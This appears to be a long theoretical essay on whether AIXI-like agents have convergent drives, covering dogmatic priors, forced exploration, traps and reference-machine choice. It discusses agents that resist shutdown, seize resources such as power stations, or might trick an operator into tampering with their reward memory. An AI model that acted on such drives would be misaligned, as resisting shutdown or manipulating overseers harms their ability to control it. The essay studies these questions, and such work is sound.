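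One of Ring and Orseau's agents cares only about survival. Its utility is 1 at each step when its code is in its original form, and 0 otherwise. They argue that even this agent will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, one action leaves the code alone, and the other deletes it for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes the second action again. If the environment changes after the last attempt, the agent never finds out, even if the second action has become the one that would keep it safe.

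In one special case, an agent that wants reward behaves exactly like the survival agent. This happens when the agent can secure full reward for as long as its code is intact, and the code can only change into a "simpleton" program that earns nothing. Reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the agent pursues reward by preserving its code. An agent that seeks knowledge also has to keep its code intact to go on choosing informative actions, but staying intact doesn't teach it anything, so survival is only a means to its goal.

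Both comparisons concern agents that already know their environment, and Ring and Orseau present them as informal arguments, not theorems. They expected learning agents, including AIXI, to end up behaving like the informed ones. Leike and Hutter's later theorem removes the general basis for that expectation, because an agent whose prior makes hell a likely result of protecting its code may leave the code unprotected.

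## Whether experience and exploration correct a bad prior

AIXI revises its beliefs at every step, so experience eventually corrects a dogmatic prior's false beliefs about actions the agent takes, but it can fail to correct those about actions the agent never tries.

### Why opinions merge only about what the agent does

Leike bases his account of AIXI's learning on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about the merging of opinions. Suppose an observer holds beliefs about an endless sequence of observations generated by some process. The theorem requires the observer to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, a condition called absolute continuity. The observer's probabilities for all future events then converge to the true ones, with probability 1. This includes events that no finite amount of data can settle. If all ravens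 are black, for example, the observer becomes ever more certain of this as it sees more ravens, even though at any point it has seen only finitely many.

Every universal prior satisfies this condition. If the prior gives the true environment weight w, the mixture gives each event at least w times its true probability. A dogmatic prior makes w smaller but never zero, so opinions still merge. Leike uses this to prove that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth.

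The theorem also requires the data to come from the process being predicted, and this condition fails for untried actions. AIXI sees only how the environment responds to the policy π it follows, so it gets no data about a different policy after the point where the two diverge. Absolute continuity holds for each policy separately but not between them, because the distribution over histories under π gives zero probability to every history that departs from π, and a departure is certain to produce one of those histories. A dogmatic AIXI can therefore predict its own rewards well and still believe that deviating from π would lead to hell.

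Resisting shutdown and seizing resources are often untried actions. An agent that has always obeyed its operators has never seen what happens when it resists, and one that has bought batteries may never have taken over a power station. Under an ordinary prior, the agent's experience of buying batteries can be evidence about what would happen if it took over the power station, because the two actions have similar results in simple environments. Under a dogmatic prior in which taking over the power station leads to hell but buying batteries does not, that experience is no evidence against the threat of hell.

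Experience corrects overestimates of the value of resources more reliably than underestimates. An agent that wrongly expects resources to help will take them, get less reward than it expected and lower its estimate, while one that wrongly expects them to do harm will avoid them and keep its error. Errors in either direction about permanent shutdown can last, as with the cliff.

### Why AIXI stops exploring under any universal prior

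AIXI does explore when it expects the information to bring more reward than exploring gives up. But Orseau showed that AIXI falls short of optimal behavior in some environment under every universal prior, not just dogmatic ones. He calls the cause the "good enough effect".

In the proof, as Leike presents it, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other starts a period of exploration without reward that lasts for nearly all of the future the agent cares about, and later periods take up an ever larger share of that future. If AIXI kept starting these periods forever, then by on-policy convergence the value it expects at the start of each one would approach the true value, which is close to zero. But AIXI always gives the true environment at least some fixed weight w, and always taking the first action there is worth 0.5. By AIXI's own calculation, its best option is therefore always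 worth at least w/2, so it can't keep choosing something worth almost nothing and must eventually stop exploring.

Another environment could be identical up to that point and then start to give full reward for exploring. AIXI would never find out, and its value would stay 0.5 below the best possible from then on. Similarly, an agent that had found some resource useless could fail to notice when the resource became useful.

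### Agents that explore more than they expect to be worthwhile

The proposed remedies add exploration that AIXI would not choose. They are usually meant to achieve asymptotic optimality, where the agent's value approaches the best value attainable from its current position in every environment of the class. The strong version requires the shortfall to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the shortfall's average over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference with two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A weakly optimal agent may keep returning to the worse arm as long as those pulls become a vanishing fraction of the total, whereas a strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling it must approach zero.

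**Knowledge-seeking agents** ignore reward, so they don't use what they learn to earn it. The version Leike favours chooses the policy it expects to change its beliefs about the environment the most. Because it never gives up exploration for reward, it learns the values of policies it doesn't follow, which AIXI may never do. An older version seeks unpredictable observations instead, so it might watch a random number generator forever.

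BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, alternates between seeking knowledge and acting as AIXI would. It calculates how much it could expect to learn over its effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries most of the discount weight. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls to zero, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever the reference machine, as long as the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

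BayesExp's exploration overcomes the dogmatic prior. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent that is 99 per cent sure that the right lever leads to hell expects to learn about 0.08 bits from a pull that would settle the matter. Once the threshold is below 0.08 bits, the agent has enough reason to explore, however bad it expects the result to be. But an agent that is 99 per cent sure a cliff is deadly also expects to learn about 0.08 bits from jumping. It may do more informative things first, but it still expects those 0.08 bits from jumping after it has learned everything else. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

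**Thompson sampling** is an older method from the study of slot-machine problems. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the real one for an effective horizon, and then draws again. If the drawn environment has higher rewards than the real one, the agent earns less than expected and gives that environment less weight. An environment with rewards that are too low loses weight when the agent acts on a better hypothesis and earns more than would be possible in that environment. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of the class, without requiring a special condition on discounting.

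Leike's version of the dogmatic prior gives 99 per cent of its weight to environments with a hell, so about one draw in a hundred produces an environment without one. If the right lever is best in that environment, the agent pulls it, and a single reward rules out every environment with a hell. The prior still determines how long this takes. If environments without a hell held only a millionth of the weight, the agent would need about a million draws.

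Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. In one of Leike's examples, one arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, an unknown arm among many others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. AIXI chooses the first arm. A Thompson sampler tries half of the others on average before finding the best one, and it can lose far more reward during the search than it gains from the slightly better arm.

Extending Thompson sampling to other kinds of agent may take more work. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their observations, so they can treat a departure from their usual policy as evidence that they live in a low-reward universe. The paper leaves adapting Thompson sampling to such agents for later research.

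**Optimism** means acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the evidence has not yet ruled out. An optimistic agent would pull the right lever as soon as one surviving hypothesis predicted enough reward there, however much weight the others had. Cohen and colleagues report that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments. An optimistic agent also loses the protection of a justified fear, because it would jump off a cliff if even one surviving hypothesis placed a paradise at the bottom.

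The strongest guarantee is for Inq, an agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to start an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it. It achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Lattimore and Hutter had concluded in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no agent could do this under any reasonable discounting, but Leike points out that their proof covers only deterministic policies, and Inq explores at random.

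### Why thorough exploration leads into traps

None of these guarantees gives the agent a reason to avoid traps. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, every policy does equally badly, so anything it does counts as optimal. Leike, using a formulation suggested by Toby Ord, writes that "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal," because an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it might contain a large reward.

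Suppose a Thompson sampler at the top of a cliff assigns a 1 per cent probability to the cliff being harmless with a large reward at the bottom, and nothing it sees from the top bears on the question. Each time it draws a hypothesis to act on, it has about a 1 per cent chance of jumping. If the cliff is deadly, the agent has an even chance of being dead after 69 draws, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. AIXI with the same beliefs could stay at the top indefinitely.

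Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it, meaning that it stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing it. They reason that the agent can never rule out a late change that makes some course of action worthwhile, so it has to keep trying everything. If an opportunity for self-destruction keeps returning and each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of success, the agent will eventually destroy itself.

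If the agent instead loses every means of destroying itself, they call it incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself. The proof assumes that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1, because an agent already close to that value could stop exploring. They note that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

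The event could also be "the agent seizes every resource within reach" or "the agent gives its resources away". A thorough explorer will eventually do each of these or lose the ability to do it, whatever its prior and goal. This is a kind of convergence, but it doesn't depend on survival or resources being useful.

Such an agent can have a survival drive at times, but its exploration will eventually override it. Between bursts of exploration, BayesExp acts like AIXI and protects itself if it believes that death would reduce its reward. A Thompson sampler protects itself whenever it samples an environment in which death would reduce its reward. A knowledge-seeker has a reason to postpone fatal experiments, because it can learn nothing after it dies, but that reason weakens as it runs out of other things to learn.

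The convergence argument applies to agents that take the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that jumps off a cliff it considers 99 per cent likely to be deadly is not doing this, so its death is not a counterexample. But forced exploration can't make the prediction of self-preservation hold. It can give the agent true beliefs about what shutdown and resources do, but only by making it break the rule that would have led it to protect itself once it had those beliefs.

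Exploration could avoid this problem if every mistake were reversible. Leike proves that a Thompson sampler's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, goes to zero if the environment allows recovery and the discounting meets some technical conditions. If recovery is impossible, there may be no good way to learn. In one of his examples, one button leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The first press determines all later reward, so the agent has only its prior to guide the choice.

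### Could training remove the effect of the prior?

In 2015, Armstrong's summary of Leike and Hutter's theorem started a discussion about whether someone outside an agent could correct its bad prior. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that there is no single correct prior. She proposed a "pure learning" phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions. She expected all universal priors to lead to the same result if the phase lasted long enough. She granted that an absurd prior would require an extremely long phase, so the choice of prior would still matter somewhat.

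Leike's thesis partly supports her. A Bayesian agent may not explore enough by itself, but he shows that it can learn to act optimally from a history produced by a sufficiently exploratory policy. An operator could therefore remove some of the false fears that suppress the convergent drives, by making the agent resist a mock shutdown or take some spare resources and then letting it collect the reward. The agent would learn that the hell it expected does not follow. An operator who wanted an obedient agent might prefer not to correct these fears.

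Wei Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. He imagined a prior that gives large weight to an environment exactly like our universe, except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun. The agent could not find evidence against this environment during training, because the only decisive test is to blow up the sun.

Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.9 from ordinary life. It expects a reward of 1 from destroying the sun if the odd environment is real, and 0 otherwise. It will want to destroy the sun if it gives that environment a probability above 0.9, and safe training doesn't change that probability. The agent would need enormous resources to destroy the sun, and would probably be destroyed in the process. The same false belief could therefore strengthen its drive to acquire resources and override its drive to preserve itself.

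Leike's thesis contains a mathematical counterpart to Dai's question. An agent could seek information until a chosen step and then switch to maximising reward. If it switches late enough, it does nearly as well as possible. But checking whether the switch is late enough requires knowing the true environment, which the agent does not know.

Dai concluded that forced training is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent will explore sensibly by itself, and may not correct a bad one. Training would help if a prior of intermediate quality reliably became good after enough exploration, but he knew of no one who had proposed such a prior. Kosoy answered that a real AI, even with the right prior written into it, would at first act on a distorted version because it couldn't work out all the consequences. This is a good reason to train a machine with limited computing power, but it doesn't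 apply to AIXI, which has no such limit.

Dai's objection matters most for the large-scale behaviour that makes people worry about convergent drives. An operator can safely test whether an agent takes a spare battery, but not whether it takes over the world's power supply. Under some priors, no number of small tests gives the agent evidence about the large case, so its behaviour there still depends on its prior.

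### Is there a minimum rate of exploration?

Armstrong hoped for a compromise between an agent that never explores and one that explores until it dies, and suggested looking for the minimum exploration rate an agent needs. Dai replied that the right amount of exploration must depend on the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run the experiment has to depend on how likely the first theory is.

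If life without the experiment is worth 0.5 and a successful experiment would raise that to 0.6, the experiment is worth running only when the first theory has a probability below 1/6. An agent with a fixed exploration rate would explore just as often whether that probability was 1 per cent or 90 per cent.

Armstrong thought that changing the exploration rate and changing the prior were equivalent in theory, and that a rate that worked well with generic priors might be easier to find than a good prior. In practice, a single rate is much less flexible than a prior, which can make an agent explore more after some observations and less after others. Cohen and colleagues add that an agent that explores randomly with probability 1/t at step t can miss features that appear only at very rare moments, and that slower rates of decline can miss still rarer ones.

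Under Armstrong's proposal, an agent with a false fear of resources can go on avoiding them for a long time if its exploration rate is low, but a high rate makes a well-informed agent take risks that it would be right to refuse. Choosing the better rate requires knowing how far to trust the agent's fears.

Cohen and colleagues later designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never resists shutdown or gathers resources, it doesn't ensure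 that Mentee will discover what those actions would achieve.

### Is refusing to explore a fault?

Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, later argued that the agent's dependence on the prior does not make it defective. He thinks choosing a reference machine is a way of encoding knowledge, so he finds it natural that a bad choice leads to bad behaviour. He also considers it reasonable for an agent to refuse a test that it expects to do more harm than good. He argues that because AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of actions and results as data, instead of leaving it to explore on its own.

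Wyeth seems right that the refusal is not a failure of reasoning. If hell did lie behind the right lever, we would praise the same agent for leaving it alone, and the agent cannot tell the two cases apart without pulling the lever. But this defence weakens the convergence prediction, because an agent can then reason perfectly well and still never seek resources that would help it.

His remedy has the same limit as Kosoy's. A history can restore drives that a false fear had suppressed, but no true history can include the result of an experiment nobody has dared to run, or what the agent experienced after its own permanent shutdown.

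## Which priors count as reasonable

Experience can't always correct a bad prior, so the case for convergence depends largely on how common bad priors are. A defender of convergence can accept Leike and Hutter's theorem and reply that the prediction was only about most agents. When two acts differ, infinitely many desires favour each, but Gallow didn't count this against a claim about most desires. By the same reasoning, a few odd priors shouldn't count against a claim about most priors.

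This is a fair reply, but it needs a meaning for "most priors".

### Counting priors takes another prior

There are infinitely many universal priors, and each ordinary one has a dogmatic version for every computable policy, so counting them doesn't put the ordinary priors in the majority. Any claim about "most" priors therefore depends on a choice of how to weight them.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes a predictor that averages over the priors defined by all universal machines. He proves that this weighted average is itself a universal prior, and that every universal prior equals some such average. A predictor that hedges across all these priors is therefore still using one of them. Young's proof concerns sequence prediction, but a lemma from Leike and Hutter has the same consequence for AIXI, because it shows that mixing a universal mixture with any environment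 in the class gives another universal mixture. They use this lemma to build the dogmatic prior, so hedging does not by itself protect against such a prior.

A claim about a population of agents, each with its own prior, runs into the same difficulty. Suppose we draw the priors at random, favouring those whose machines have short descriptions. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and we can design a language that gives the dogmatic machines short descriptions.

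### Equal weights remove the drives

Gallow and Tarsney derived predictions from even-handedness about goals, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that even-handedness about environments can leave an agent unable to learn from experience. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version for classification, where an algorithm sees some labelled cases and guesses the labels of the rest. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the known labels are no evidence about the unknown ones, and every algorithm does as badly as random guessing. For example, someone who reasoned this way would think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

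*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) considers reward-seeking agents in environments that have finitely many states and never return to a state they have left. It proves that if all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent has the same expected score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

For any state and action, the proof pairs an environment that gives a reward of 0 for taking that action in that state with an otherwise identical environment that gives a reward of 1. The agent takes that action in that state at most once, and the two environments treat it the same way until then, so it cannot tell from its past which one it is in. Every reward is therefore equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does.

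For example, suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, lives for two steps, and gets a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. Each environment is a table of six rewards, two for the possible first actions and four for the possible pairs of actions, so there are 64 possible environments. If all 64 are equally likely, an agent that presses left and gets a 1 still expects a reward of 0.5 from either action on the next step.

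An agent whose prior is even-handed about environments has no convergent drives. It could watch a hundred robots stop when someone pressed their off switches and still expect the same reward whether or not it pressed its own. It would also expect no more reward with batteries or money than without them. This is because the agent doesn't know what its actions do. An agent that is even-handed only about goals does know, so some of its behavior can still be predicted.

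Hibbard points out that the universe itself seems never to repeat a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The problem is therefore the equal weighting, not the type of environment. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems misguided and absurd in any real situation, and recommends a general bias towards structured environments.

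Lattimore and Hutter adopt such a bias, Solomonoff's prior, and prove that some algorithm then beats random guessing on large enough two-label problems. This happens because a very simple rule, such as "every label is 1", keeps at least a fixed weight however large the problem grows, so an algorithm that has seen only 1s can gain by guessing 1 again. They describe the result as extremely weak, and they warn that unequal weights alone are not enough, because some unequal distributions have symmetries that leave every algorithm equally good. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior likewise leaves every policy equally good for agents with a finite lifetime. We can therefore predict something about an agent only if its prior is biased in a suitable way.

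### Short compilers

A prior that favours simplicity is the obvious candidate, but what counts as simple depends on the reference machine. One response is to accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) does for its theory's predictions. That works for forecasting observations, but applied to AIXI it would leave no convergent drives, since a suitable machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

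A milder response is to exclude only strange machines. Leike and Hutter consider judging a machine by its compilers, meaning the extra bits that one machine needs in order to run another's programs. A machine with a tiny program for some enormously complicated world would be hard for an ordinary machine to imitate. They therefore suggest requiring a short compiler in each direction between the candidate and a trusted machine U. They also calculate upper bounds on the compilers for their own bad machines:

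| Bad machine | Bits for U to run the bad machine | Bits for the bad machine to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can run itself, and the other K terms are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of m, π and ε.

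The requirement works well against the indifference prior but badly against the dogmatic prior. If the agent lives for a million steps, the bad machine behind the indifference prior needs a million extra bits to run U. For ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.6, so the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine, plus about one more for the factor of ½ in the dogmatic mixture. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to run the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and policies like "never touch the batteries" or "press the off switch at step 100" have short descriptions.

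Seven bits is a very small difference between two machines. An interpreter that lets one everyday programming language run another is far longer, so a limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would also make ordinary languages count as strange by one another's standards. Even a short compiler can change the weights greatly, because they depend exponentially on its length. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if each of two machines can run the other using a compiler of at most c bits, the normalised weight of an environment can differ between them by a factor of up to 4^c, which is 16,384 for c = 7.

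The requirement also needs a trusted machine to start from, so it leaves the choice of U open, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. Someone who started from the dogmatic machine would find fairly short compilers in both directions between it and the ordinary one, and would have no grounds for calling the ordinary machine unnatural or for giving up the dogmatic one.

### Letting the machines vote

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid relying on a trusted machine. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defined the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, had mentioned his early work as an attempt to make algorithmic probability unique and objective.

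His idea is that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. For example, a machine could print a particular string of a million random bits when given the one-bit program 0, and otherwise behave like an ordinary machine whose programs all start with an extra 1. This unnatural machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the unnatural one, because the emulating program has to contain the random string.

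Müller therefore imagined a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at one of them, which receives random bits. After each bit, the machine behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. If the share of time spent at each machine settled to a fixed value regardless of the starting point, those shares would be a natural weighting of machines. Strange machines would get little weight because the walk would seldom reach them.

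No such stationary distribution exists, because the walk can move along an endless chain of machines and never return. Müller constructs this chain from universal machines. The i-th machine reads i bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into the next machine in the chain. The chance of returning is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, so the probability of never returning is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 0.29.

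Smaller collections of machines can have a stationary distribution, but Müller proves that no single collection is the natural one. If a collection has a stationary distribution, then renaming the outputs of all its machines, by any computable rule that pairs old names with new, gives another collection that has one too. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. AIXI's rewards are among the machine's outputs, so a renaming that swaps the codes for rewards of 0 and 1 turns a machine on which endless reward is simple into one on which hell is simple.

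Müller's argument rules out a uniquely natural machine, but the convergence prediction does not need one. The prediction would hold if all the plausible machines led to the same drives. However, the argument does not establish which machines are plausible. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that researchers agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Agreement is enough for bounds on prediction, but it is not evidence that an agent using the agreed machine will act sensibly.

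### Symmetric priors

Another proposal is to require the prior to treat reward and punishment symmetrically. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, offer this as one answer to Leike and Hutter's question about which properties a good machine should have. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and require every environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore scores exactly 0 on Legg-Hutter intelligence, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image.

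Symmetric machines are easy to make. Each program starts with one of two keywords, and the second reverses the signs of the environment's rewards. Alexander and Hutter's proof shows that this trick can turn any machine into a symmetric one, including a dogmatic machine, so symmetry does not determine a particular prior.

Symmetry does weaken the threat of hell, though. Suppose that the policy π ignores rewards, that the underlying mixture is already symmetric, and that the agent gives 99 per cent of its belief to hypotheses about what follows a departure from π. Symmetry divides this belief equally between a hell with a reward of −1 forever and a heaven with a reward of 1 forever, and the agent can't tell which is true while it follows π. The two cancel, so if the best departure is really worth 0.9, the agent values it at 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. Without the heaven, the agent would value it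 at about −0.98. The agent will now abandon a policy that earns −0.5, but it will stay with one that earns 0.02 and still miss nearly all of the available reward.

Alexander and Hutter also leave the reader an exercise about a different symmetry, in which swapping the names of the actions doesn't change complexity. A prior with this symmetry can still be dogmatic. Suppose rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and an agent gives 49.5 per cent of its belief to "hell follows unless I always press left", the same to "hell follows unless I always press right", and the rest to an ordinary mixture. At the start it has no dogmatic reason to favour either button. If it happens to press left and gets a positive reward, this refutes the dogma about pressing right and raises its belief in the other dogma to about 98 per cent, so it keeps pressing left. If the buttons are ON and OFF, the symmetry removes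 any advance bias towards survival or shutdown, so we can't predict in general which dogma the agent will end up with.

### An ordinary programming language

Most people first think of a simpler approach, which is to pick an ordinary programming language and build nothing peculiar into it. In the 2015 discussion of Leike and Hutter's theorem, Armstrong suggested C++, for example, and thought such a choice should avoid the problem. When someone else said that only a language designed to cause trouble would cause it, he replied that he instinctively agreed but that this was not proof.

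Legg and Veness (2011) provide some evidence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, an eight-symbol language that they extended slightly so that environments could include randomness. They ran each program as an environment and measured how much reward several learning agents collected. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the expected order, from an agent acting at random up to an approximation of AIXI. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which it wrote observations and rewards, made little difference to this pattern.

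BF was the first and only machine Legg and Veness tried, which they took as a hopeful sign that it wasn't a lucky choice. *Universal Intelligence* likewise reports that the ranking of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But these comparisons test how well learning algorithms do across many environments, not how much weight BF gives to a hell that an agent would never trigger. Reading the programs wouldn't settle this either, since Legg and Veness found many environments of around 30 symbols incomprehensible.

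Hibbard gives a better reason for optimism. He recommends specifying environments in an ordinary language with numerical variables, because short programs of this kind tend to give similar results for similar actions. An agent can then learn about an untried action from similar ones it has tried. Under such a prior, a world where the first nine batteries help and the tenth brings eternal punishment needs an extra condition, which makes its program longer and so lowers its weight.

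### What 20 extra bits buy

Suppose, for example, that adding "and hell follows if the agent departs from π" to an environment takes 20 extra bits on some ordinary machine. This penalty gives the version with the hell 1/2²⁰, or about one millionth, of the weight of the version without it. The ratio stays the same as long as the agent follows π.

By the threshold from the earlier section, a hell at these odds deters the agent only from departures that would raise its value by about a millionth. If π is worth 0.5, the agent will depart for anything worth more than about 0.5000005. More generally, a hell that costs k extra bits deters relative gains of up to 1/2^k:

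| Extra bits | Odds of hell | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 1 to 128 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

Resources that raise an agent's value from 0.5 to 0.9 are a gain of 80 per cent, so even a hell that took only one extra bit to describe would not deter the agent from acquiring them. On the dogmatic machine, however, the hell outweighs the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1 when ε is 0.01, which is enough to deter the agent from pursuing even a hundredfold gain.

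A mirror hypothesis, "full reward follows forever if the agent departs from π", might also take about 20 bits to describe, and it favors departing. If departing is worth 0.9 in the ordinary case, the hell hypothesis lowers its expected value by 0.9 millionths and the mirror hypothesis raises it by 0.1 millionths. The two effects cancel exactly only when departing is worth 0.5, but at these odds neither matters much.

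So the drives survive if hells take many bits to specify. But that conclusion depends on several assumptions. The most obvious is the 20-bit figure, which is invented and would differ from machine to machine. The example also counts only one hell. A million different 20-bit hells, all triggered by the same action, would together be about as likely as no hell, and nobody has shown that hells on an ordinary machine don't add up in this way. Mirror hypotheses also don't have to take the same number of bits as hells. In many languages, a program that stops or crashes produces no reward, and stopping may take fewer bits than giving full reward forever.

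The example also relies on rewards that lie between 0 and 1. If a hell could be a million times worse than anything else is good, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be enough to deter the agent. AIXI's rewards are bounded, but convergence arguments are also meant to cover agents whose utilities may be unbounded.

### Is a dogmatic agent intelligent?

Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents, so a defender of convergence could argue, without appealing to natural machines, that an agent trapped by an imaginary hell isn't intelligent. Legg-Hutter intelligence seems suited to this argument, but it also depends on a prior. Leike and Hutter prove three corollaries about what happens when the agent's prior differs from the measure's.

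Corollary 13 supports the defender, since it shows that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the score is calculated with an ordinary prior. The lowest-scoring agent minimises reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it. A program with a long enough table of that agent's responses scores almost as low, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy the program.

Corollary 14 leaves AIXI unchanged and instead alters the measure so that AIXI scores badly. It gives 99 per cent of the measure's weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

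By Corollary 15, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score close to the maximum under some universal mixture. Anyone who calls the passive agent unintelligent has to explain why intelligence shouldn't be measured with that mixture.

These results are less surprising given how few environments determine an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Hibbard showed in 2008 that for any chosen environment there is a machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half the value that agent achieves in that environment. Alexander, Du and colleagues prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) that, under weak technical conditions, any measure that averages performance over environments equals performance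 in some single environment, up to a constant factor, so choosing such a measure amounts to choosing one environment in which to test agents.

The defender can then choose the actual world as the standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) compares universal AI with an agent that starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth, and notes that such agents do better here. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, even though a real self-driving system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. By this standard, if no hell exists, an agent that passes up useful resources for fear of hell is less intelligent than one that takes them, whatever either believes.

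This seems the right standard for anyone who wants to know what agents will achieve, and it does not depend on a reference machine. But it makes the convergence thesis much less informative, because intelligent agents then pursue what helps them almost by definition. The standard is also hard to apply in advance. To judge which agents would succeed if they tried to seize a power station, a forecaster has to predict the result of an action nobody has taken, and that prediction depends partly on their own prior.

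An agent's actual success is also a poor test for dogmatism when little is at stake. Suppose an agent earns 0.89 and could earn 0.90 by taking more resources. It scores almost as well as an agent that takes them, so it would count as highly intelligent even though it leaves the resources alone.

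## Less contrived priors that weaken or strengthen the drives

Leike and Hutter built the dogmatic prior to prove a theorem, and nobody would actually give it to an agent. But researchers have had independent reasons to consider other unusual beliefs, such as uncertainty about what people want and the suspicion that the world is a simulation. Several of these beliefs also weaken or strengthen the convergent drives.

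### An agent that cares only about the current episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove under certain assumptions that a learning agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) will probably lose all interest in outside power in the long run. They present it as an exception to instrumental convergence. BoMAI resembles AIXI, but it acts in episodes and maximises only the current episode's reward. A human mentor explores for it, and when the mentor is not exploring, BoMAI plans with the single most probable environment instead of the universal mixture. It works in isolation, so it cannot affect the outside world until the episode is over and its rewards are final.

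The short horizon makes outside power useless to BoMAI. A patient AIXI would give up 10 units of reward in this episode to gain influence that would bring it 100 in the next. BoMAI would refuse the same trade because it counts only the 10 units it would lose in the current episode.

However, BoMAI acts on what it believes, and it has to learn what its reward depends on. Cohen and colleagues point out that two hypotheses can fit all its experience. One is that the reward is whatever the human operator enters. The other is that the reward is the number in one of the computer's memory cells, which someone outside could later alter. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the prior has to determine which one the agent believes.

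Their prior penalises memory. If a hypothesis needs ℓ cells of working memory to predict what happens within an episode, its weight includes the factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode takes extra memory. The penalty therefore favours hypotheses that treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and compute the changes afterwards, when memory use isn't penalised. An agent has no reason to interfere with a world it believes is frozen.

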